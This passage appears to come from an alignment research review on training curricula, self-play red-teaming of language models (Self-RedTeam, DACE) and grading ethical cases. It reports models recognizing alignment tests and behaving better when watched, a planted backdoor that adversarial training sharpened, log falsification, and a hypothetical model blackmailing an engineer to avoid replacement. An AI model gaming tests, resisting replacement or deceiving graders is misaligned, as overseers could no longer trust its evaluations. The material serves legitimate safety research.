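Learnability could be a poor guide to wrong goals, however. If a corner-seeking mouse never finds the cheese in a distinguishing level, p and the learnability are both 0, although the regret is 1. If it finds the cheese by chance in one attempt out of ten, the learnability is 0.09, well above the 0.01 of a level it solves 99 percent of the time. Learnability would therefore help only when the agent sometimes follows the right goal instead of the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization.

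Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, proposed a better way to find the hardest levels. In their example, most random mazes contain a key and a door that the agent can ignore, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. An estimate based on the agent's best score so far misses these levels until the agent has solved one. Their measure instead uses the agent's predictions of its future reward, and gives a high score to levels where the result is worse than the highest prediction the agent made along the way. It improved every method they tried it with. But the predictions can be too optimistic about impossible levels, so the researchers give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. A level in which the agent always follows the wrong goal would also be discarded, because the agent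 would never have solved it.

### Regret in language models

One way around this is to give the model a hint, which can reveal abilities it never shows unprompted. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write training tasks as small computer programs, each with a hint that gave the main idea but not the answer. The same model then attempted each task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The difference in average reward is the estimated regret. In one task, the average was 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, a regret of 0.35. If the hint makes no difference, the model has either mastered the task or can't do it at all.

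A model with 30 billion weights averaged 58.3 on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning after this training, compared with 53.0 after training on the best fixed set of tasks. None of the tests measured values. Regret also only partly determined which tasks the system chose, since more than half of the task writer's reward depended on whether the model succeeded in roughly 40 to 60 percent of its attempts.

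Something similar could work for values. Suppose a model points out the flaw in the founder's business plan in two attempts out of ten, but in nine out of ten after a reminder that the founder needs the truth more than encouragement. The gap of 0.7 shows that the model can give the honest answer but usually doesn't without the reminder, so the problem is its disposition rather than its skill. A rule that favours success rates near 50 percent would rank this case lower, even though the trainer needs cases like it.

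### What the method assumes about ethical cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the trainer can train on distinguishing situations once they are found, and that the reward in those situations is correct. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy in a maze.

Moving the cheese in a maze takes one line of code, but a realistic temptation to commit fraud needs a plausible company, documents and colleagues. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes an attempt to have a language model generate scenarios that would expose misaligned values. When the model started from a list of motives and risky actions, its scenarios were often shallow or unrealistic, and most followed a few patterns. The researchers then assembled scenarios from components such as a role, a set of tools and a memory, but still had to filter out contradictory or repetitive ones.

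Some distinguishing situations may be almost impossible to create in training. A model that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking would be exposed by a situation in which nobody seems to be, but this is hard to create because training checks every response. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that if no situation available before release is distinguishing, developers will need other methods, such as having the model ask an expert when it meets something unfamiliar. Another of their experiments is somewhat encouraging. Its distinguishing levels put the cheese only within a limited area around the corner, yet in some cases the regret-based methods still produced mice that found it anywhere in the maze. Mild temptations might occasionally prepare a model for severe ones in the same way.

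Incorrect rewards are more dangerous because an adversary would amplify their effect. Suppose the grader's approval decides the marks on the 1,000 questions. An honest model now has a regret of 1 on the ten questions where the grader is mistaken, since flattery would earn full marks there. The adversary would find those ten questions and train the model on them until it learned to flatter. With ordinary shuffling, the same incorrect marks would affect only 1 percent of the training.

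Disputed cases cause a different problem. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm and nothing to show which. An agent earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and loses 1 for choosing the wrong one, so guessing averages 0, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 1. The guessing agent's regret, which is the gap between those two scores, stays at 1 however long it trains. If ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, the adversary eventually picks only T-shaped ones, and the agent stops improving on mazes it could still learn.

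The case of the family that wants to hide a grandmother's diagnosis could have the same effect. If half the graders favour telling her and the case doesn't show which grader will mark it, the regret never disappears. An adversary could then devote most of the training to that dispute while the model continued to flatter founders. Beukman and colleagues propose holding the agent's behaviour constant on the highest-regret levels once it can't improve there, and then minimizing regret on the rest.

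Regret also doesn't distinguish a missed opportunity from a disaster. An assistant that writes an adequate business plan when an excellent one was possible could have the same regret as one that leaks the founder's plan to a competitor. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest comparing results with two reference points. The baseline value is the value of what would have happened with no AI at all, and the orthogonal value is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. In their toy example the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so a result of 3.9 would lose half of the baseline value. The adequate business plan would probably be above the baseline and the leak well below it. A trainer could use this measure to give more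 weight to the most catastrophic cases.

### The comparison with a coach

An adversary that selects levels by regret resembles a coach more closely than a fixed curriculum does. Prioritized level replay works like the dedicated pitcher in Ericsson's baseball example, and level editing adds variations on the pitch the batter struggles with. As in deliberate practice, the selection changes as the learner improves.

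But a good coach knows why the batter misses, whereas the adversary has only an estimate of regret, which was wrong in the experiment with keys and chests. A coach can demonstrate a stroke that the student has never managed. An estimate based on the learner's own best score leaves out any better result the learner has never achieved. A coach also chooses exercises the student is ready for, while the level with the highest regret may be too hard for the learner to learn anything from.

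The coach's student usually wants to hit the ball but lacks the skill. The corner-seeking mouse can already reach the cheese and needs a reason to change its goal. The reward in the distinguishing levels provides that reason, and the order in which the mouse meets those levels may not matter much. Domain randomization presented levels in random order and still produced the right goal once about 10 percent of them were distinguishing, or 1 percent in the world with the dish.

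A developer who already knows which ethical cases separate honesty from flattery could therefore try adding more of them. Replacing 90 of the 990 uninformative questions with such cases would raise their share from 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that a random batch of 32 contains none would fall from about 72 percent to about 3 percent. The right share for a language model may differ greatly from the right share for a mouse in a maze. An adaptive search is more useful when the developer doesn't know what the wrong goal is or which cases would reveal it.

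## Self-play and adversarial training of language models

An opponent that plays to win also finds a learner's weaknesses, without having to estimate regret. In self-play, a learner improves by playing against copies of itself or a partner that learns alongside it. The method became famous through board-game programs. Since 2025, several research groups have used it to train language models to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. This training adapts to the learner much as a coach does, but so far it has covered only a small part of good behaviour.

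### A curriculum without a teacher

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and a network with random weights. For each board position, the network produces a probability for every move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. The program then uses the network to search through possible continuations, which gives a better set of move probabilities, π. It chooses moves for both sides in this way. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

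$$(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p.$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, though it used about 5,000 specialized processors to generate its training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72.

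AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without anyone ranking positions by difficulty. Its first games were between two players that moved almost at random, and its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) calls this a moving curriculum and tests it in a card game. Agents that always played their current selves won 43.5 percent of games against a rule-based strategy called Smart, compared with 40.6 percent for agents that played earlier versions of themselves. They even did better against Smart than agents that had trained only against Smart, which may be because a predictable opponent keeps steering the game into the same kinds of position.

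Self-play can also lead a learner through a cycle of strategies without making it any harder to beat. A rock-paper-scissors player might learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a remedy in which the learner also plays saved versions of itself. As in difficulty filtering, the trainer can favour even matches by choosing each opponent in proportion to x(1 − x), where x is the learner's chance of beating that opponent.

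Skill learned through self-play can be narrow. The same method worked for three games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Why self-play needs a clear winner

The rules of chess determine who won, even when both sides play badly. Most conversations about ethics have no such rules, so somebody has to judge the result, and self-play can go wrong quickly if that judgment isn't based on anything outside the model.

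In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short computer programs and predict their output. In one version, the model answered each problem 16 times, and the reward for an answer was the share of the 16 that agreed with it. Accuracy rose from about 14 percent before training to 67 percent when a filter admitted only programs that ran properly and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 percent, although the model's answers agreed with one another almost perfectly. Rewarding answers that matched the true output, instead of answers that agreed with one another, didn't prevent the collapse, because the training set filled with programs that had no stable output.

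The collapse was also easy to miss because accuracy on separate test problems held up until the filter let through far more than 5 percent of the faulty programs. At 5 percent, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44. A similar filter for ethical cases would have to exclude disputed ones, such as the grandmother's diagnosis, but running a case twice wouldn't show whether it is disputed.

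*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that most self-play research on language models covers tasks with checkable answers. Without a measure of success, there is no way to identify tasks just beyond the learner's ability, so the part of the system that sets tasks may swing between trivial and impossible ones. AI judges are an imperfect substitute for that measure. In 150 comparisons where length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge, GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54 percent of the time, barely above chance. Written marking criteria raised this to 75 percent.

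Self-play can still help when there is no winner and loser. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), models practised a negotiation game that could be cooperative, competitive or a mixture. Their scores rose 14- to 17-fold, and when negotiating with people they scored 2.5 to 6 times higher than untrained models. That game awards points by fixed rules, whereas *SCOPE* (2026) used self-play on questions with many acceptable answers, with documents as the source material. It needed quality filters and a length penalty to stop the models from exploiting the reward.

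### Adversarial training

Researchers developed adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs that make it fail, largely for image classifiers. These can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. If x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change from a permitted set Δ, and L the error of a network with weights θ, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

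The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the changed images. Both parts repeat, because a change that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights.

This worked, but it usually made classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, partly because they could no longer rely on faint patterns that were informative but easy to disturb. The classifiers also remained vulnerable to changes outside Δ. *Learning to Verify* (2026) gives this vulnerability as a reason not to draw broad conclusions from a test with one kind of attack.

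Text classifiers have a similar weakness. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on one way of altering characters and tested it on others. The filter did at most 2.3 percentage points worse than one trained on every kind of attack when tested on five alterations of the same class, but 19.8 points worse on lookalike letters. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) found that training on one family of attacks that insert a sentence into a text also protected against other sentence-inserting families, which have a similar surface form.

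Some protection may not require searching for attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected internal components of a language model. The defence rejected 96.4 percent of attacks on average when trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, and 96.6 percent when trained on three families of harmful request, two of them disguised. Researchers should therefore compare any adversarial method with training on plain examples.

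### Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, combines self-play with adversarial training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays both attacker and defender. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a plainly worded request, which is harmful in half of the training data and harmless in the other half.
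2. It rewrites the request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and responds. Each side can reason privately before it writes.
4. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

The main reward has one part for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

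| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | The harmful help requested | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Help | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Further rewards keep the output in the right format and discourage the attacker from changing the purpose of the original request. The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

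Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified game in which the defender maximizes a reward and the attacker minimizes it. If the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, then the defender's response to every prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. The defender could therefore guarantee an average of zero by refusing everything, so its average at equilibrium can't be lower. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker could gain by switching to it, which an equilibrium rules out. "Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium.

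The researchers trained three Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and two versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, one of which had lost its earlier safety training. They compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The results below are for the largest Qwen model. Both trained versions of that model also had supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

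| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Successful attacks, Do Anything Now | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Suspicious-looking but harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Win rate in general conversation | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play did clearly better on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied its plain training requests, but no better on Do Anything Now. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became almost perfect against them, but less of its protection carried over to other attacks. Self-play also used about 50 percent more training samples, so the attacks were not the only difference between the two methods.

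The attacker also benefited from a changing opponent. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the attacks in Self-RedTeam. This variety matters because the defender can learn only from the attacks used in its training.

The effect on general ability was mixed. Without fine-tuning on conversations, the 14-billion-parameter model's conversational win rate fell to 21.0 percent after self-play, but training on fixed attacks also lowered it to 22.5 percent, so self-play wasn't the main cause. With the fine-tuning, win rates held steady or rose slightly for all three Qwen models but fell from 24.7 to 21.4 percent for the ordinary Llama model. When a rival group ran the public code on Llama, the win rate on a version of the same test fell much further, from 29.9 to 13.1 percent, and the score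 on a broad test of knowledge fell from 69.3 to 64.8 percent.

Liu and colleagues also tested attack methods not used in training. For the largest Qwen model, the success rates of two methods that automatically refine a single message fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent and from 17.0 to 10.5 percent. A method that spreads the attack over several messages still succeeded 66 percent of the time, down from 76 percent.

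### What the successors changed

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) objected to two features of Self-RedTeam. They argued that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe, so they trained the attacker and defender as separate models. They also argued that exactly opposite rewards make the attacker's task too easy, because it is rewarded even for confusing the defender into producing gibberish. Their attacker must instead make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. Their judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 69.6 to 8.5 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for Self-RedTeam.

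They then changed one component at a time. Freezing the attacker, so that it stopped learning, raised the rate from 8.5 to 16.6 percent. Keeping the adaptive attacker but having the judge score each response separately raised it to 30.8 percent. Removing a moving average that smoothed the models' updates raised it to 49.5 percent. The adaptive opponent helped, but in this system the form of the feedback and the stability of training mattered more.

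Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tested a curriculum in which the attacker practised against a fixed model before attacker and defender trained together. Without this practice, the defender soon wins almost every round, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. The defender then has little left to learn from. Over three runs, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded an average of 21.8 percent of the time with the practice and 32.1 percent without it. But the standard deviation without it was 16.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The HarmBench result, 4.9 against 7.1 percent, was less noisy. This is some evidence that preparing the attacker helps, but it doesn't show that the defender should meet easy cases first.

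Their attacker also settled into a few favourite approaches, which may explain why the defender remained weak against unfamiliar ones. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, address this problem and the defender's tendency to forget old attacks. They divide attacks into 120 types, from 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and reward the attacker for using neglected types. A store keeps attacks that have worked. If an attack has since succeeded s times and failed f times, including its first success, its estimated threat is

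$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

An attack with one success and no failures scores 2/3, while one with 20 successes and no failures scores 21/22, or about 0.95. The system brings back the most threatening attacks, and occasionally ones it has little data on. Older results gradually lose weight because the defender has changed since.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DACE lowered the success rate of one unfamiliar automated attack from 44.4 to 17.8 percent, compared with 31.9 percent for Self-RedTeam. It helped much less against attacks spread over several messages. An attacker with ten strategies for each harmful request succeeded with at least one of them 94.9 percent of the time before training and 79.1 percent afterwards. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) reports another modest gain from a better search for attacks. On average, attacks succeeded 8.8 percent of the time,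 compared with 11.9 percent for the strongest earlier defence.

### New values or better test-taking?

A model could improve on all of these tests without acquiring better values. It might learn what attacks look like, or learn to recognize a test and give the response that testers want. In the 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, adversarial training could teach a model to recognize more precisely when to show its planted bad behaviour.

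Self-RedTeam and DACE both gave some protection against attack methods absent from training, which doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the objection, that the model just memorizes attacks. Suspicious wording is also a poor guide to what to refuse, because half of the training requests are harmless and a model that refused everything suspicious would lose points. The defender therefore has to pay some attention to what a request is for. But its limited protection against attacks over several messages suggests that much of what it learns is tied to the form of the training game.

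The possibility that a model recognizes tests is harder to rule out. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario "metagaming". In March 2026 it reported results for its reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although that training included no such tests. Later alignment training didn't reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent by release.

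Another test gave the model a reason to falsify a log. Between the same two points, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had started acting well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. If training corrects a model that predicts the wrong reward, the model may learn to predict the reward better more easily than it learns a new motive.

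Other developers have seen models behave differently in tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model recognized many alignment tests and then generally behaved "unusually well". However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted the internal activity of a model trained to behave differently in tests, which made it behave in a test as it did with real users. Developers with access to a model's internals could use this method as a check.

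None of this shows that Self-RedTeam taught its models to recognize tests, because OpenAI studied a different kind of training. But more attacks of the same sort can't show whether it did, since even an unfamiliar attack is recognizable as an attack. A more informative test would contain no suspicious request. For example, a model that keeps a firm's books might find a mistake of its own that no one else has noticed. Practice at refusing may not make the model more honest in that situation, even if its refusals are sincere.

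### A sparring partner is not a teacher

Self-play reproduces several parts of deliberate practice. The opponent keeps the task near the edge of the learner's ability, the learner gets feedback after every round, and DACE's store of successful attacks gives the defender repeated practice on its weak points.

Unlike a music teacher, who knows how the passage should sound, the attacker in Self-RedTeam learns only to make the defender fail. The judge can recognize harm and refusal but doesn't describe what a wise response would have been. In Self-RedTeam's reward table, a reply that turns a harmful request towards a safe alternative scores less than a flat refusal. Paulus and colleagues' judge favours safe alternatives, but it too only chooses between responses the defender has already written. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), rewards from an AI judge can be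 no better than the judge itself, so self-play may produce a model that is only very good at satisfying its judge.

A game about honesty could partly avoid this. The attacker could plant a flaw in a business plan, record it in a private note, and then pose as a founder who badly wants praise. The defender would win by pointing out the flaw, and the judge could check the defender's answer against the note. Rounds with sound plans would stop the defender from inventing flaws. The game would work less well for suspected fraud, where the evidence is incomplete, and not at all for the grandmother's diagnosis, where there is no agreed answer to record.

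Self-play also leaves the effect of order unclear, because the opponent changes the selection, content and order of the cases at the same time. Researchers could isolate the effect of order by saving every attack from a self-play run and training fresh copies of the original defender on those attacks, some in the original order and others in random orders. If the copies trained in random orders resisted new attacks as well as the others, the benefit of self-play would come from the cases it finds, and a developer could collect those cases once and train on them in random order.

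## Whether ethical cases can be ranked by difficulty and graded reliably

Curricula and deliberate practice depend on a measure of difficulty and on feedback that identifies mistakes correctly. In mathematics, a program can mark each of a model's attempts at a problem, and the share that are correct shows how difficult the problem is for that model. Some ethical cases allow a similar check, but others have no agreed answer.

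### Pass rates and the edge of ability

Difficulty filtering keeps tasks with an intermediate pass rate, p, which is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, shows why this helps. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes that response more likely (if it is positive) or less likely (if it is negative). *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the formula as

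$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where R_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that task. If seven of eight attempts pass, the failed one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the software sets every advantage to zero and the group gives no signal.

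For a pass-or-fail reward, whose variance is p(1 − p), this happens to a group of eight with probability

$$p^8+(1-p)^8.$$

| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Groups of eight that give no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% |

A pass rate of 0.1 is as uninformative as one of 0.9, so the edge of a model's ability is a fairly broad band around 0.5. *DRIFT* (2026) puts this band between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83 percent of groups contain both passes and failures.

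Several recent methods restrict training to a band of this kind. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that draws mathematics problems until it fills a batch with those in a chosen range, such as 0.25 to 0.75. The average gain on five tests was 4.2 percent for a model with 3 billion weights and 4.5 percent for one with 7 billion. Filtered training also overtook ordinary GRPO with less than half as many updates.

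*ReNCE* (2026) trains a model only on problems it fails at least half the time but occasionally solves. Problems outside this range can return later, so harder problems enter and easier ones leave as the model improves. This produces a curriculum without anyone ranking the problems in advance. To save computation, the method also permanently removes any problem with a pass rate above 0.8.

That last rule makes sense for algebra but would be dangerous for ethical cases. Suppose that in 15 percent of attempts, a model blackmails the engineer who plans to replace it. Its pass rate is 0.85, so the rule would discard the case as mastered. Even without the rule, rare failures are difficult to train away. If the model blackmails the engineer in 1 percent of attempts, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no blackmail, and a trainer would need 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing it at least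 once. When one attempt in a group contains blackmail, the formula gives that attempt a large negative advantage of −2.65. A trainer who cares about rare but serious failures should therefore run more attempts on such cases instead of dropping them.

### How many attempts a ranking needs

A pass rate measured from a few attempts is only an estimate. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time and is given eight attempts, it will fail all eight 43 percent of the time, and the problem will then look impossible.

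Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much this affects lists of hard problems. They used a Qwen model with half a billion weights and 1,023 mathematics problems, and counted a problem as hard if its pass rate was 0.1 or lower. They calculated the agreement between two lists by dividing the number of problems on both by the number on at least one. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, which means two lists of 100 problems would share about 77 to 84. They project that an agreement of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

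The disagreement came mostly from problems near the threshold, and most of it was not caused by differences in training. When Chakma and colleagues evaluated the same model twice, with 32 attempts per problem, the two lists differed about 81 percent as much as lists from separately trained copies. The rule for combining results mattered even more. Earlier researchers studying "unlearnable" problems had left out any that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. That rule kept 74 of 292 hard problems, while leaving out only those that earned no reward in any of the five runs kept 228.

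Ethical cases would probably be harder to rank than these problems, which have exact answers. A trainer doesn't need hundreds of attempts to see that the shopper's question about the jacket is easier than the manager's suspected fraud. But if a trainer sorted 1,000 cases after eight attempts at each, much of the order in the middle of the list would be random. If an experiment found no benefit from a curriculum based on that order, the poor ranking might be the only reason.

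### Complex, tempting and disputed cases

Pass rates suit some ethical cases better than others because cases are hard for different reasons. The philosopher Jason Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, distinguishes complex choices from challenging performance. A choice is complex when a person has limited time to weigh many interacting factors. Performance is challenging when a person knows the right thing to do but still needs self-control to do it. Chess involves complex choices, but players can easily make a good move once they have found it. Dog trainers face both difficulties because they have to work out how to change an animal's behaviour while managing fear and fatigue.

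A case can also be hard because it is disputed.

| | Complex | Tempting | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A model that keeps a firm's books finds payments that look like fraud by its manager. | A model could blackmail the engineer who plans to replace it. | A family wants to hide a terminal diagnosis from a grandmother. |
| What makes it harder | More documents, weaker evidence, more possible suspects | More to gain, or less chance of discovery | More evenly divided opinion |
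| Does it have a pass rate? | Yes, if the author of the case knows the answer and the grader can recognize a good response | Yes, for the wrongful act itself | Only for the parts on which graders agree |

Someone writing a fraud case can decide who took the money, include the evidence and record the answer. A second version, in which the payments are innocent, would catch a model that always reports fraud. A program could then check whether the model reached the right conclusion. But the quality of a response also depends on whom the model tells and how certain it sounds, which a grader has to judge. If the case is as hard for the grader as for the model, the pass rate measures agreement with the grader more than the quality of the response.

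Tempting cases are often easier to grade, because the model either sends the threatening email or doesn't. But their pass rates depend heavily on details such as whether the model thinks it is in a test. A trainer could measure the temptation by comparing two versions of the same case. Suppose the bookkeeping model reports its own mistake in 95 percent of attempts when an auditor will check the accounts, and in 60 percent when nobody will. The accounts are identical, so the model is equally able to find the mistake in both versions, and the 35-point gap reflects the temptation to keep quiet.

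Two models with perfect pass rates can still differ in whether they were tempted to act wrongly. Swartwood discusses the philosopher John McDowell's view that a fully virtuous person isn't tempted at all. On this view, someone who suppresses the urge to tell a racist joke has a worse character than someone who doesn't want to tell it. Similarly, one model might refuse to blackmail an engineer after weighing the benefits, while another never considers it. A trainer could look for this difference by increasing the benefits of blackmail until one model gives in.

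Disputed cases can appear to have a pass rate when they don't. Imagine that a model points out the flaw in the founder's business plan in half of its attempts, and every grader rewards it for doing so. In the diagnosis case, the model always recommends telling the grandmother, and half the graders approve. The average reward is 0.5 in both cases and the variance is 0.25, so a difficulty filter would treat both as ideal. A standard formula shows where the variance comes from:

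$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid y]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid y)\big],$$

where y is the model's response. The term before the plus sign measures how much the average reward differs between responses, and the term after it measures how much graders disagree about the same response. For the founder the two terms are 0.25 and 0, and for the grandmother they are 0 and 0.25. Training can use only the differences between responses. The trainer can separate the terms by sending each response to several graders.

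Developers of other systems already check where the variance comes from. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) describes a model that converts documents into structured data and receives a score on a continuous scale. Pass rates don't apply to such scores, so its developers filter tasks by score variance and check whether that variance reflects differences in reading skill or only formatting errors.

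Ethical responses may also need scores instead of passes and failures, and GRPO can magnify small differences between scores. If seven responses about the diagnosis score 7.0 out of 10 and one scores 7.1, the formula gives the higher one an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would give a single success among seven complete failures. A difference of 0.1 could easily come from an inconsistent grader. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), which covers tasks whose answers a program can't check, recommends removing groups with little variation for this reason. Its filter measures variation in the model's certainty about individual tokens and keeps roughly the top 10 percent of prompts. Training on a few hundred high-variation prompts worked better than training on the whole collection, which made the model collapse.

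Parts of a disputed case may still have a genuine pass rate. Graders who disagree about whether to tell the grandmother might agree that a response should find out what she has said she wants to know and shouldn't invent a more hopeful prognosis. The trainer could reward those parts and leave the final recommendation unscored.

A single list from easy to hard would mix these problems. The fraud case and the founder's business plan could both have a pass rate of 0.5, even though the model fails the first because it lacks the skill to solve it and the second because it isn't inclined to be honest. The hint test from the research on regret would help separate them. It would make more sense to rank complex cases by how much evidence the model has to sort out, rank tempting cases by how strong the pressure is, and leave out cases whose verdicts are disputed.

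### Difficult examples in preference training

Preference optimization offers another way to measure difficulty, because the trainer can observe how long a model takes to learn each pair of responses. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used this approach with DPO. They began with the margin by which training favours the chosen response:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right].$$

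Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, π is the probability that the model gives a response, π_ref is that probability before preference training, and β is a constant. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

A pair's learned step is the point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4. The researchers measured this on 300 pairs held back from training, so that the order of the training data would not affect the result. Across 40 training runs with four models and different samples of data, the models learned the pairs in much the same order, which suggests that some pairs really are harder than others.

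Calculating learned steps takes a lot of compute, because it requires an evaluation after every update. Validation loss takes less. It is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin for a pair the model hasn't trained on. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a margin of 0 gives 0.69, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. Gao and colleagues split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They repeated this three times and averaged the scores. Average validation loss correlated with average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93 for every model.

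They then compared three training methods on two datasets, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights:

- all the pairs in random order
- all the pairs from easy to hard
- only the easiest 50 or 60 percent, in random order

Training on the hardest pairs made models worse, reducing their win rate by 9.4 percent in one set of experiments. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard gave about the same results as shuffling the easy pairs, until the sorted data reached the hard ones. The benefit therefore came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. In a later test with a Mistral model, training on the easiest half of the data raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5 to 28.9 percent. Some of this gain came from longer responses, but the length-corrected rate still rose from 15.1 to 27.1 percent.

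Larger models could use more of the hard data. For Qwen models, the share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64 percent with 3 billion weights to 81 percent with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a smaller model's capacity. A 7-billion-weight model also did slightly better when the pairs were ranked by its own losses rather than by those of a 3-billion-weight model. So although models learn pairs in a similar order, the point at which a pair becomes too difficult depends on the model.

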